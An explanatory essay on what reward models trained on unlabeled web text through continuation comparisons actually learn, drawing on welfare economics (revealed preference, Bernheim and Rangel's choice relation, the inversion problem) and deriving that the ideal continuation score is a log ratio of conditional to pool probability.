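# Whose preferences does a reward model learn from unlabeled web text?

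## Reward models, web text and the candidate answers

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number scoring how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and other AI systems. The system produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several finished answers. Because a trained system drifts towards whatever earns a high score, its behavior depends heavily on what the scoring is based on.

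Reward models usually learn from people who compare pairs of responses, often as paid work. Researchers have recently begun to train them also on web text that nobody has labeled to show which passage is better. We can at least identify who made the paid comparisons, but it is much harder to say whose preferences a model learns from web text. The possible answers range from people's considered values to no one's preferences at all.

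Some training doesn't use a reward model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of where training signals come from, describes a common setting in which a fixed rule compares the system's output with a known answer or runs it against a set of tests. This works for an arithmetic problem, but not for an example in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in which two chatbots each write a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. There is no answer key for which poem is better, so somebody's preference has to decide.

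### Training on human comparisons

In the standard procedure, a person sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Developers then train a reward model on the pooled comparisons of many crowdworkers and optimize the language model against its scores, as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describe in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce most of these comparisons for the popular systems, though some chat applications also show ordinary users two answers and record which one they pick. Comparisons suit this purpose because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

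To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number. At first the numbers mean nothing. The comparisons give them a meaning by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

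P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a probability of about 73% that a judge prefers A. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give 95%. As Lambert points out, only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. A score therefore has meaning only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

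Training makes the formula agree more closely with the judges. Suppose the annotator in this example picked B, which the model had given a probability of 27%. The loss, the penalty that training tries to shrink, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, or about 1.31. If the annotator had picked A, the loss would have been 0.31. After a pick of B, the update raises B's score relative to A's, and the update is larger when the old scores made that pick less probable.

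Lambert stresses that a "preferred" response is only better than the alternative shown with it, and both may be wrong.

### Two ways in for unlabeled text

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, kept the formula but used no human judges. They split passages of mathematical web text into an opening of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an ending of 1,024. The true ending counts as the chosen response to its opening, and the endings of the other passages in the same training batch count as rejected responses. Each pair of a chosen and a rejected ending is a continuation comparison. A batch of 32 passages has 31 rejected endings for each opening, which makes 992 comparisons. Fan and colleagues call the method reward-based scaling, and it improved their reward models on standard tests.

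Web text also influences a reward model less visibly, through its base model, the language model from which it starts. The base model has already learned to predict large amounts of text, much of it from the web, and adding a scoring layer and training on human comparisons does not erase that learning. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models differed in their values because of their base models, even where the human comparisons were identical. A reward model's scores may therefore depend partly on web text even if its developer never made a continuation comparison.

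Some designs deliberately add a stage of training on unlabeled data. *GRAM* (2025) applies the idea of a foundation model to reward models: the model learns general knowledge from unlabeled data, and developers then adapt it to particular tasks. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) built a later version that produces written reasons along with its verdicts and needs little or no further tuning for many tasks. A pretrained reward model like this saves work for everyone who adapts it, but it could also pass on to all of them whatever preferences it learned from the unlabeled data.

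### Revealed preference and the price of judgments

The hope that raw text carries preferences resembles an old idea in economics called revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they choose. If pears and apples cost the same and a shopper takes the pears, the economist infers that she prefers pears. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers an AI system that does what a person's behavior reveals the person to prefer. In its favor, the system can access the data, and welfare economics has studied the approach at length.

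In a human comparison, a person chooses between two options, and the recorded choice reveals a preference. To interpret web text the same way, we have to treat the writer as the chooser, the sentence they wrote as the choice, and all the sentences they could have written instead as the options not chosen. Fan and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind when they suggest that much of the supervision usually credited to human preferences "may already be latent in large text corpora".

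Labs would like reward models to learn preferences from unlabeled web text, partly because it would save money. Lambert estimates that good human preference data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. A smaller contract, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, costs roughly $500,000, and a good deal of what labs buy never reaches a final model. Fan and colleagues say continuation comparisons have "essentially zero annotation cost", but their own cost estimate weakens the point a little because it is for machine labor. They estimate that having the language model GPT-4o write and judge the roughly 850,000 pairs in ten well-known preference datasets would cost about $5,700 in all, less than a cent per pair. Free text therefore saves a lab a lot of money compared with human annotators, but almost none compared with GPT-4o.

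Scale is probably the better argument for using web text. The web has far more text than any annotation contract covers, and doubling the batch size yields about four times as many comparisons. Fan and colleagues also raise problems with human labels that more money would not fix. Annotators disagree and make mistakes, and as systems improve, people may no longer be able to judge their output.

But choices can be misleading, Gabriel notes, because people choose things that harm them when they don't know the consequences, are addicted, or discount the future too steeply. Many different reward functions also fit any given behavior, so behavior alone cannot identify the right one. Gabriel therefore distinguishes revealed preferences from informed preferences, which are what a person would want if rational and informed. He concludes that inference from large bodies of human data cannot by itself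 settle what AI ought to do. Economists face the same problem when they study shoppers and savers. A cautious rule they use ranks an option above another only if the person never picks the second while the first is available.

### Four candidate answers

One possibility is that a reward model that learned part of its scoring from web text has picked up people's considered values, meaning what they would endorse when informed, attentive and given time to reflect. For example, a woman who nursed her father through dementia might spend several evenings writing a guide for other families, and cut a paragraph she no longer believes before posting it. If the web consisted of pages like hers, a model that learned from it would come fairly close to learning people's considered values.

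People don't spend evenings on much of what they post. A man whose last train has just been cancelled writes something vicious about the railway staff and regrets it by breakfast. He wrote the post on impulse, meaning that he did it in the moment and may reject it on reflection. If a copy survives in a web archive, a training procedure that cuts documents in two treats it exactly like the dementia guide, counting the true ending as chosen.

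Web text also reflects producer incentives, the reasons for publishing that serve the publisher, such as advertising income, search ranking or status. Online pancake recipes, for example, often begin with a long personal story because a longer page has room for more advertisements. Fan and colleagues print a smaller example from their training data, a web page with a question about the height of a room whose floor measures 24 by 48 feet and whose space diagonal is 56 feet. After giving the answer, 16 feet, the page recommends the site's related online calculators, encourages the visitor to watch a tutorial video, and lists similar problems. If the cut falls just after the question, the "preferred" ending includes these recommendations along with the answer, even though a student who wanted the height of the room expressed no preference for calculators.

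The remaining candidate is that the model learns no one's preferences, only which text fits together. For example, an opening that says to cream the butter and sugar fits with an ending about eggs and flour, but not with one about tire pressure. A model can learn to tell these endings apart without learning what anyone prefers. Fan and colleagues themselves describe the signal in web text as continuation consistency and local coherence.

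The arithmetic of the batch supports this answer more than one might expect. With two passages, each ending counts as chosen after its own opening and as rejected after the other. Suppose a reward model ignores the openings and scores endings only on merit, giving 2 to the better-written ending and 1 to the worse. It assigns the right result a probability of 73% in one comparison and 27% in the other, for a total loss of about 1.6. Scoring the two endings equally would give a lower total loss, about 1.4, and the model can get below that only by detecting which ending belongs to which opening. During this stage of training, the model can therefore learn to reward merit only where merit helps an ending fit its opening, as when a correct next step fits a mathematics problem in a way that a blunder usually does not.

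What counts as fitting also depends on what engineers compare the real text with. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) extends the direct method to pictures. The model learns to score a web caption above an altered copy of it. Two versions trained on separate halves of the alterations tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucination (descriptions of things not in the picture). The paper concludes that the procedure for altering captions specifies the reward. If the scores reflect anyone's preferences in that case, they arguably include those of the engineers who designed the alterations.

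The four answers are compatible. The page about the room contains a correct solution that its author would presumably defend, some self-promotion, and a lot of text that is merely coherent.

### The writer, the reader and the user

The question "Whose preferences?" can also be misleading because it doesn't distinguish between the writer of a text, its reader, and the person who later uses the AI system. For example, the writer of a lender's web page about short-term loans wants applications. The reader wants money by Friday and might do better with a credit union. Two years later, the user asks a chatbot whether to take out such a loan. A continuation comparison made from this page treats the writer's ending as the good one, regardless of what the reader or the user would prefer.

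The loan page also shows that "considered" can be ambiguous. Publishing the page was a considered decision, but its advice is nobody's considered view of what a borrower should do. The copywriter was well informed, paid attention and had weeks to revise, and would defend every line as effective copy without believing that the loan is good for the reader.

In a human comparison, an annotator reads two answers and picks one on behalf of a user he or she will never meet. The annotator may represent that user poorly, but has at least reacted to the text. In a continuation comparison, nobody reads the two texts and picks one. Readers may have influenced the page before anyone collected it, since writers who want an audience write what they think will get one, but only indirectly, through the writer's guess about what readers will click on.

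Users are absent from both kinds of training data unless the developer collects comparisons from them. Lambert and colleagues argue that the organization building the application is responsible for whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them. With web text, that responsibility begins with the choice of pages. Fan and colleagues trained only on mathematical material, and only on the subsets that the datasets' makers had marked as higher quality.

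## How economists infer a person's good from inconsistent choices

Suppose a woman can have $10 on Tuesday or $15 on Wednesday, and she counts any money that arrives after the day she decides at half its value. If she decides on Tuesday, the $15 is worth $7.50 to her, so she takes the $10. If she decides on Monday, she halves both payments, to $5 and $7.50, and chooses the $15. The payments and their dates are the same in both cases, but her choices conflict, so an economist who wants to infer what is good for her has to decide which choice shows it.

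Economists call her pattern present bias. In the standard formula, the value that she puts on a series of payments on day t is

U_t = u(c_t) + β[δu(c_{t+1}) + δ²u(c_{t+2}) + …]

Here u(c) is the benefit of receiving the amount c. The factor δ multiplies that benefit once for each day of delay, while β, the present-bias factor, multiplies it once if it isn't immediate. The woman has β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Ordinary impatience, such as β = 1 and δ = 0.5, would not make her switch. She would take the $10 whether she decided on Tuesday (10 against 7.5) or on Monday (5 against 3.75).

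Many economists who use this formula treat β as a defect and side with her Monday choice. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, objects that the formula fits her behavior equally well if Monday's choice is the distorted one. Perhaps happiness lies in living in the moment, and people overthink the future. He wonders whether economists who recommend the far-sighted standard to everyone are just successful workaholics who want other people to be like them. We also can't assume that Monday's choice reflects her considered values and Tuesday's an impulse, because we know when she made each choice but not how carefully.

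### The unambiguous choice relation

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a way to judge a person's welfare without favoring her Monday choice or her Tuesday choice. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is an ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that can change what a person chooses without being part of what she gets. Ancillary conditions include the timing of a decision and the default that applies if she does nothing. In the example, X contains "$10 on Tuesday" and "$15 on Wednesday", and d is the day on which she decides.

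Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating options from ancillary conditions by asking what stays the same when somebody else decides. A planner who must give her a red car or a green one can go by what she would pick, because the car has the same color whoever picks it. "Chosen by her on Tuesday" stops being true when the planner chooses, so it counts as an ancillary condition. Treating "$10, chosen on Monday" and "$10, chosen on Tuesday" as different options would mean she never contradicted herself, but if we wrote every circumstance into the options, no option would ever come up twice, and her past choices couldn't guide anyone deciding for her.

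They then define the unambiguous choice relation, written P*:

x P* y if, in every situation (X, d) that offers both x and y, she does not choose y.

She doesn't have to choose x in all those situations, since she may prefer a third option to both. In the example, neither payment ranks above the other, because she chose each when the other was available. She would choose a Wednesday payment of $25 on both Tuesday (12.5 against 10) and Monday (12.5 against 5), so based on those two choices it would rank above the $10. Any Wednesday payment between $10 and $20 leaves the two unranked.

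P* can't be circular. If it ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a, then when offered all three she couldn't choose b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. But she does choose something, so such a ranking is impossible. This matters because a planner who followed a circular ranking could swap her from one option to the next forever and count every swap as an improvement.

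The proof requires a situation that offers all three options together. Someone who only ever chooses between pairs could choose a over b, b over c and c over a, which would make the ranking circular. Annotators' comparisons could contain such a cycle too, but a reward model's scores would not show it, because if a scores higher than b and b scores higher than c, a must also score higher than c.

P* also never contradicts a choice, because x P* y is false by definition if she ever picks y while x is available. Nobody can therefore cite P* to argue that she should have had x instead. Among the rankings with this property, P* makes the most distinctions. If another ranking puts x above y where P* doesn't, she must have chosen y in some situation where x was available, and the other ranking contradicts that choice.

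However, P* often leaves options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is one other flavor, but takes nothing when there are thirty. One could argue that taking nothing is best for him, because he chose it from the full range, or that strawberry is, because he prefers it whenever the decision is manageable. P* doesn't rank either option above the other. Sometimes a partial answer is still useful. If the most a person will pay for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how the seller presents it, Bernheim concludes that owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her.

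Over longer periods the gaps become very large, because people can also decide in stages. Suppose the woman can have $10 on Tuesday or $30 on Thursday. On Tuesday the $30 is worth 15 to her, so she would wait if she could lock it in. But if she waits, somebody will offer her $16 on the spot on Wednesday in place of the $30. She would accept, since on Wednesday the $30 is still worth only 15 to her. She foresees this on Tuesday, when the $16 is worth only 8 to her, and takes the $10. She has chosen $10 when $30 was available, so P* no longer ranks the $30 higher.

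Bernheim and Rangel prove that once such staged choices count, a later payment ranks higher only if it is still larger after being multiplied by β once for every day of delay. Even with a mild β of 0.95 and no other discounting, a payment a year away would have to be more than a hundred million times as large as one today to rank higher. They accept that the criterion may help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

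### Suspect choices and mistakes

To get more rankings from P*, an analyst has to exclude some choices. Bernheim and Rangel call the choices that remain the welfare-relevant domain. Because fewer choices remain to contradict one another, P* can gain rankings but not lose them.

Bernheim and Rangel's main reason for excluding a choice is that the chooser probably misunderstood the options. Suppose a man chooses x when he hears both options described, but y when part of the description is written. If we learn that he got the written part in a dark room, we would go by his choice of x. We would do the same if an eye doctor certified that he was blind, or if a brain scan showed damage to the circuits that process vision. Simpler evidence can be enough, such as a test showing that he didn't know a crucial fact, or his own statement that he had overlooked something. Where there is no hard evidence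 but reasonable people would suspect confusion, Bernheim and Rangel classify the choice as provisionally suspect, and anyone who disagrees can check how the conclusions change when the choice is included.

Addiction is their most ambitious case. They argue from neuroscience that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's system for forecasting rewards whenever drug-related cues are present. An addicted person's choices around those cues therefore rest on faulty forecasts, and a better guide to the person's good is what they choose when the cues are absent, for example when they commit in advance to stay away from the drug.

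They define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that the person's choices in non-suspect situations contradict. Both conditions are necessary, as one of Bernheim's examples shows. Norma can have a red box of apples or a yellow box of pears. She misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas, and takes it because she likes bananas better than apples. Her false belief makes the choice suspect, but she may also like pears better than apples, in which case she chose the right box for the wrong reason. She has made a mistake only if she would take the red box after looking inside both.

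This definition avoids the circular reasoning that Bernheim finds in much of the literature, where economists identify mistakes as choices that go against a person's true preferences, then infer those preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. The definition relies on evidence about what the person understood, which we can investigate without knowing what she prefers.

The woman with the $10 and the $15 fully understands her options on both days, so neither choice is suspect and neither is a mistake, even if she is sorry on Wednesday. Bernheim does not accept regret as proof of a mistake, because that would favor the view after the event over the view before it without good reason. The traveler who abused the railway staff online after his train was cancelled knew what he was writing, so his post isn't a mistake in this sense, even if he regretted it the next morning. It might be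 one if he thought that only his friends could see it.

Bernheim and Rangel also consider inferring a person's good from the choice the person makes most often and ignoring the exceptions. They see two problems. There is no single right way to count choices, because one can add variations of any situation at will. And people may decide best in a rare situation, for instance if they misunderstand their options unless somebody presents them in one particular way. Both problems seem relevant to web text, because a model trained to predict text learns what is common, and a page that someone wrote under unusually good conditions counts no more than any other.

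The woman can't settle the matter herself by deciding which of her choices should count. To be useful, that decision would have to come on Monday or earlier. She would then make it at a distance from the money, and whether distance helps or distorts is what is in dispute. In Bernheim and Rangel's framework, a choice about choices is one more choice situation, and adding situations to the domain can only remove rankings from P*. To let her decision settle the conflict, we would have to give it more authority than her ordinary choices. We could ask her to choose whether it should have that authority, but then we would need a reason to defer to that choice too, and so on without end.

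The notion of considered values gives reflective choices this kind of authority, whether a person reflects alone or with an AI system's help. That may well be right, but it needs an argument that doesn't rest on the choices themselves.

### Modeling what comes between goals and choices

Other economists make stronger assumptions so that they can infer more from choices. They suppose that a person has stable goals, model how those goals lead to choices, and then work backwards from the choices. Kőszegi and Rabin do this for betting, in work described by both Bernheim and *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016). Suppose a fair coin has come up heads three times in a row, and a bettor can have a ticket that pays $10 if the next flip is heads or one that pays $8 if it is tails. He takes the second. If he cares only about money, he must think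 tails is more likely than heads, or he would not have accepted the smaller prize. His choice reveals a false belief, the gambler's fallacy, and we can infer that he would have chosen the $10 ticket had he known the true odds.

The method infers both the bettor's goal and his mistake without a brain scan or quiz, but it assumes that he cares only about money. If he simply enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads, doing so is not a mistake.

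Rubinstein and Salant use the word "frame" for much the same thing as an ancillary condition, and assume that a person's underlying preferences stay fixed while different frames trigger different mental shortcuts. In one of their models, the frame is the order of a list. For example, a diner might read down a menu and order the first dish that seems good enough. If he orders the third, we can infer that he prefers it to the first two, but we learn nothing about the fourth, which he never considered. Someone who didn't know about the shortcut would wrongly conclude that he had rejected the fourth. Bernheim points out that Rubinstein and Salant assume the shortcut and leave it to others to verify. Eye-tracking could test whether people stop reading when they reach a dish they find good enough.

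He also raises a more basic difficulty. Suppose economists all agree that a person takes the option with the highest value of s among those whose value of u is above some threshold. One economist thinks u measures how much good an option does and s how noticeable it is, so people pick the most noticeable option that is good enough. Another thinks u measures how noticeable an option is and s how much good it does, so people pick the best option among those they notice. A third thinks u and s are two sets of goals that the person struggles to reconcile. All three make the same predictions, but they disagree about what is good for the person.

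In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) apply to online platforms a model in which each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self with different goals. The reflective self weighs whether using the platform is worthwhile, but as long as the content is tempting enough, the impulsive self continues without considering that question.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, the first video of a session is worth 5 to the reflective self, later ones are worth nothing, and every video takes up time worth 1. If the impulsive self carries on after each video with probability p, the average session lasts 1/(1 − p) videos. A platform that raises p from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles the average session from 2 videos to 4, but cuts the net benefit from 3 to 1. Above p = 0.8, the average session does more harm than good, and a reflective self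 who foresees this will stop opening the app. Until then, someone who looked only at the viewing figures would have thought the user was getting happier.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) generalize the point in *The Inversion Problem*. An inversion problem arises when an algorithm predicts behavior but its designers care about a mental state behind the behavior, such as a preference or an expert's real opinion. Their example is a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. It reliably restocks the milk. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and had limited the habit by buying only a few small bags. The pantry detects that the bags empty quickly and replaces them with large ones, then with more large ones. It predicts what the owner will eat very accurately, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than he or she wants to.

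More data of the same kind would improve the pantry's predictions without making it more helpful. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the task to sonar. A submarine's instruments record only how long a sound takes to return, and the crew needs physics to turn that time into a distance. Similarly, they argue that developers need psychology to turn behavior into an estimate of what a person wants. They see the same problem in medical software trained to imitate radiologists. Studies suggest that radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, and software trained on their judgments will copy the errors they make when tired along with their sound judgments.

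The comparison with sonar makes psychology look somewhat more reliable than it is. A crew that doubts its sonar can measure the distance some other way, and physicists established the speed of sound in water without using submarine readings. It is harder to think of an independent way to measure what the pantry's owner really wants. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and say in the same footnote that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Their definition already settles the conflict between the owner who buys small bags and the owner who empties large ones in favor of the first. Most people would probably agree with them about Doritos, but Bernheim and Rangel would want to know what the owner had misunderstood.

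### The objection that there is no inner chooser

All these methods correct a person's choices, which raises the question of what they correct them towards. Infante and colleagues argue that behavioral economists have implicitly pictured people as perfectly rational agents trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. On this view, removing the errors would reveal a consistent set of preferences, but Infante and colleagues see no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

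To test the idea, they imagine a man called Joe whose choice of food in a cafeteria depends on what is at the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a computer's memory and all published information. There is no obvious reason why the position of the cream cake should not affect SuperReasoner's choice too. Seeing a cake can make a person want it, and wanting a cake is not an error of reasoning that greater intelligence would fix.

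Experiments show how hard it can be to say which choice is correct. In a study by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had been given a coffee mug asked a median price of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but we can't tell from these figures whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch. The time of asking also looks irrelevant, but the data don't show whether an apple or a Mars bar is the right choice.

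Infante and colleagues accept that mistakes are easier to identify in some cases. When energy companies sell an identical product at different prices and a household ends up with a more expensive tariff, we can safely call that a mistake. The tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, but there is no such ranking of apples and Mars bars.

The objection does not apply to P* itself. Bernheim is at least as skeptical about inner preferences as his critics. He thinks people have no ready-made ranking in their heads and put one together when they have to choose, with weights that may depend on the context. P* allows for this because it doesn't require choices to be consistent. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, agrees that P* involves no inner rational agent, but he objects to the removal of suspect choices.

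According to Sugden, Bernheim replied in 2021 that the framework corrects only errors of fact or logic. It does not change what Bernheim calls direct judgments, which are judgments about the things a person cares about for their own sake. When Norma forgets what is in the yellow box, we correct her belief about its contents but not her taste in fruit.

Sugden accepts the example of the boxes but thinks that real cases are rarely so clear. He cites an experiment by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, who described the same investment in two ways. For example, $100 might "earn 6% a year for 12 years" or, equivalently, "pay $201 after 12 years". Many people value the two descriptions differently. If such a person also does badly on questions about compound interest, the experimenters treat her valuation of the $201 version as the correct one. Sugden replies that a rate of return and a final sum are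 like two languages, neither more correct than the other. An untrained person probably just reacts to the description, without first working out the final sum and then weighing it against the wait, so there may be no separate factual belief to correct.

Who is right seems to depend on what she is thinking. If she ignores compounding, she will falsely expect $172 from the 6% version, and her valuation deserves no more deference than Norma's choice of the yellow box. If she has no sum in mind and finds 6% unexciting, Sugden's objection is much stronger. A quiz on compound interest can't distinguish these cases, but asking her what she expects to receive might, as might testing whether she would pay to learn the actual amount.

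Thoma (2021), in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics*, defends Bernheim and Rangel against Sugden. According to Sugden, Thoma suggests thinking of a person's underlying preferences as those they would reach by reasoning well, with good information, from their current interests. Sugden replies that those interests may also shift from moment to moment with whatever has caught the person's attention. In that case, someone who reasons well from their interests after lunch could reach different preferences than if they had started in the late afternoon, and neither set would be more truly their own.

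*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents a formal version of the dilemma as an impossibility result. It separates two principles that economists use to infer welfare from choices. The first is consumer sovereignty, roughly the idea that a person's own choices decide what is good for her. The second is that what is good for her should not depend on irrelevant context. These principles conflict when her choices do depend on such context, because no fixed ranking can agree with choices that change.

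If Infante and colleagues are right, even a single author may have no single set of considered values to find in web text. A person might give one answer after an evening's thought, another after a week's, and a third after talking to a friend, with no deeper fact that makes one of them the real one. "What this person would endorse on reflection" may therefore describe a range of answers, although some judgments would still be better informed than others.

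### Behavior alone cannot separate goals from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation would settle these disputes. They treat behavior as the result of two unknowns: a reward function R, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner p, which describes how the agent, with all its biases, turns wants into actions. We observe only the behavior, p(R), and many different pairs of p and R produce the same behavior.

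The woman's two choices, for example, fit at least four accounts. Perhaps she wants as much money as possible and her planner is biased towards the present. Perhaps she is perfectly rational and wants to take $10 when she decides on the day and $15 when she decides in advance. Perhaps she wants exactly the opposite and is perfectly irrational, so her planner always picks the option she wants least. Or perhaps she wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. We can extend each account to fit any other choices we observe, so watching her for longer won't eliminate any of them.

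Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do under the principle of Occam's razor, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Given a full description of what she does, the odd accounts take only a few more words, such as "and that is exactly what she wants" or "and she wants nothing". The account we would find sensible has to spell out her goals and a realistic list of human biases, so it is likely to be longer. A preference for simplicity can therefore favor accounts that are useless as guides to her good. An AI system that learned that she wants nothing would have no reason to help her, and one that learned the opposite of what she wants would do harm.

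The difficulty goes beyond the familiar one Gabriel mentions, that many reward functions fit the same behavior. Observing the agent in more varied situations narrows the possible reward functions when the planner is known to be rational, but not when the planner is unknown.

Economists can infer a person's good from inconsistent choices by adding assumptions that don't come from the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. For example, Kőszegi and Rabin assume that a bettor wants more money, which lets them interpret a strange bet as a sign of a false belief. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's deliberate choices show what she wants more accurately than her automatic ones do. Bernheim and Rangel assume that a choice deserves deference if the person understood the options.

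Bernheim adds his own rule about which explanations to accept. He takes seriously the claim that Norman really prefers salad, but never orders it out of habit, only if there is some setting in which the habit breaks and Norman does order salad. This rule excludes many of the stranger explanations, but nothing Norman does could prove that the rule is right.

People's reports about themselves can help, but only with a further assumption about how those reports relate to their good. Bernheim gives the example of patients with a colostomy, an operation that reroutes the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. They report being about as happy as everyone else, yet are often willing to pay large sums to have the operation reversed. He thinks they have probably changed what they mean by the middle of the happiness scale. Someone who took their ratings at face value would conclude that the operation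 had not made them worse off.

Web text contains many such reports, including confessions of regret and advice that the writers don't follow themselves. A model could learn from them which choices people tend to disown later. It would still need an assumption, from its developers or elsewhere, about whether a person's decision to eat the Doritos or what they wrote about it the next day is better evidence of their good.

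## Whether a sentence on the web counts as a choice

To infer preferences from web text, we have to assume that people choose something when they write a sentence, and that training measures what they chose. We start with the second assumption, which is easier to examine because we can work out exactly which scores a continuation comparison favors.

### What a continuation comparison measures

Take one prompt, p, and two endings, a and b. Suppose that ending r follows p with probability P(r|p), and that the wrong endings come from a general pool in which r has probability q(r), whatever the prompt. A comparison of a with b can then arise in two ways. Either a is the true ending and b came from the pool, which has probability P(a|p) × q(b), or b is the true ending and a came from the pool, which has probability P(b|p) × q(a). If we know only that the pair consists of a and b, Bayes' rule gives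 the probability that a is the true one:

P(a is true) = P(a|p)q(b) / [P(a|p)q(b) + P(b|p)q(a)]

Dividing the top and bottom by q(a)q(b) makes this simpler. If R(r) stands for the ratio P(r|p)/q(r), then

P(a is true) = R(a) / [R(a) + R(b)]

The Bradley-Terry formula has the same form, with e^(score of a) and e^(score of b) in place of R(a) and R(b). The model therefore gets every pair right if e^score is proportional to R, which means that the ideal score is

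s(p, r) = log[P(r|p)/q(r)] + c(p)

Here c(p) can be any number that depends only on the prompt, since it cancels when we subtract the scores of two endings to the same prompt.

Training pushes the scores towards this formula because the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose a is the true ending in 75 of every 100 comparisons with b. A model that assigns a probability of 75% to a has an average loss of 0.56. The loss is 0.65 if the model assigns 90%, and 0.69 if it assigns 50%. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves the general result for any comparisons in which the winner and the loser come from independent draws.

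Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, had already proved a similar result for models that learn to rank a true item above random ones. They wanted to recover P(r|p) itself, so they corrected for q(r) during training. Fan and colleagues do not, so the pool still affects their scores.

Their wrong endings are the true endings of other passages. If the batches are random, q(r) is therefore how common r is in the whole collection, and the ratio P(r|p)/q(r) is how much more common r is after this prompt than in the collection overall. By Bayes' rule, the ratio also equals the probability of the prompt given the ending, divided by the overall probability of the prompt. An ending thus scores well if the prompt is easy to guess from the ending alone. A beautifully written ending that could follow any prompt equally well scores zero,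 apart from the constant.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent the right scores, training that finds the lowest possible loss, and a pool that contains every ending that might follow the prompt. Real training doesn't fully meet these conditions. Fan and colleagues used 11 million tokens, or about 7,000 passages of 1,536 tokens each. An ending of 1,024 tokens hardly ever occurs twice, so the model can't count how often it follows a prompt and has to generalize from similar texts. Fan and colleagues also add a small penalty for scores far from zero, which keeps the constant c(p) from drifting but makes the gaps between scores somewhat smaller than the formula implies.

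The assumption of a general pool is also doubtful. In the setup that worked best for Fan and colleagues, many of the wrong endings came from the same web page as the prompt. The derivation still works if we replace q(r) with a pool that depends on the prompt, but the ranking can change a lot.

### A question about a job in another city

Suppose somebody asks online whether to take a job in another city. The text after the question might be a slogan, such as "Follow your dreams!" It might instead be careful advice to compare rents, talk to one's partner and ask the employer about a trial period. A third possibility is an advert for a moving company.

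| Ending | Probability after the question | Probability in the pool | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Careful advice | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 2.30 |
| Advert for movers | 0.03 | 0.001 | 30 | 3.40 |

Plain likelihood, meaning how often each ending follows the question, ranks the slogan first, then the advert, then the advice. The continuation score ranks the advert first, then the advice, then the slogan. The slogan comes last because people post it under everything, and the advert comes first because it appears almost only near questions about moving. The model would rank the advert above the advice with probability 30/(30 + 10), or 0.75.

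Now suppose the wrong endings come only from pages about moving house, where adverts for movers are common. Let the probabilities in this pool be 0.03 for the advert, 0.02 for the slogan and 0.002 for the advice. The ratios become 1 for the advert, 2 for the slogan and 5 for the advice. The advice now ranks first, and beats the advert with probability 5/6, or about 0.83.

The three rankings differ, although people wrote exactly the same replies to the question each time. The ranking therefore depends on the training objective and the pool of wrong endings as well as on the text. With the last pool, good advice ranks first only because it is rare on other pages about moving, so equally rare bad advice would rank just as high.

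The continuation score has an advantage over plain likelihood because it doesn't penalize advice that people can word in many ways. A slogan has only one wording, but the likelihood of advice is split among its wordings, so each has a small likelihood. If the advice has ten equally common wordings, each has a probability of only 0.001 after the question. Each is also ten times rarer in the pool than the advice as a whole, so the ratio for each is still 10.

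### Likelihood as a record of choice

Some researchers interpret likelihood as a reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that any language model trained to predict the next word already contains a reward function, which can be written in terms of the probabilities the model gives to words. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that training a model to copy demonstrations is mathematically equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain the demonstrator's behavior.

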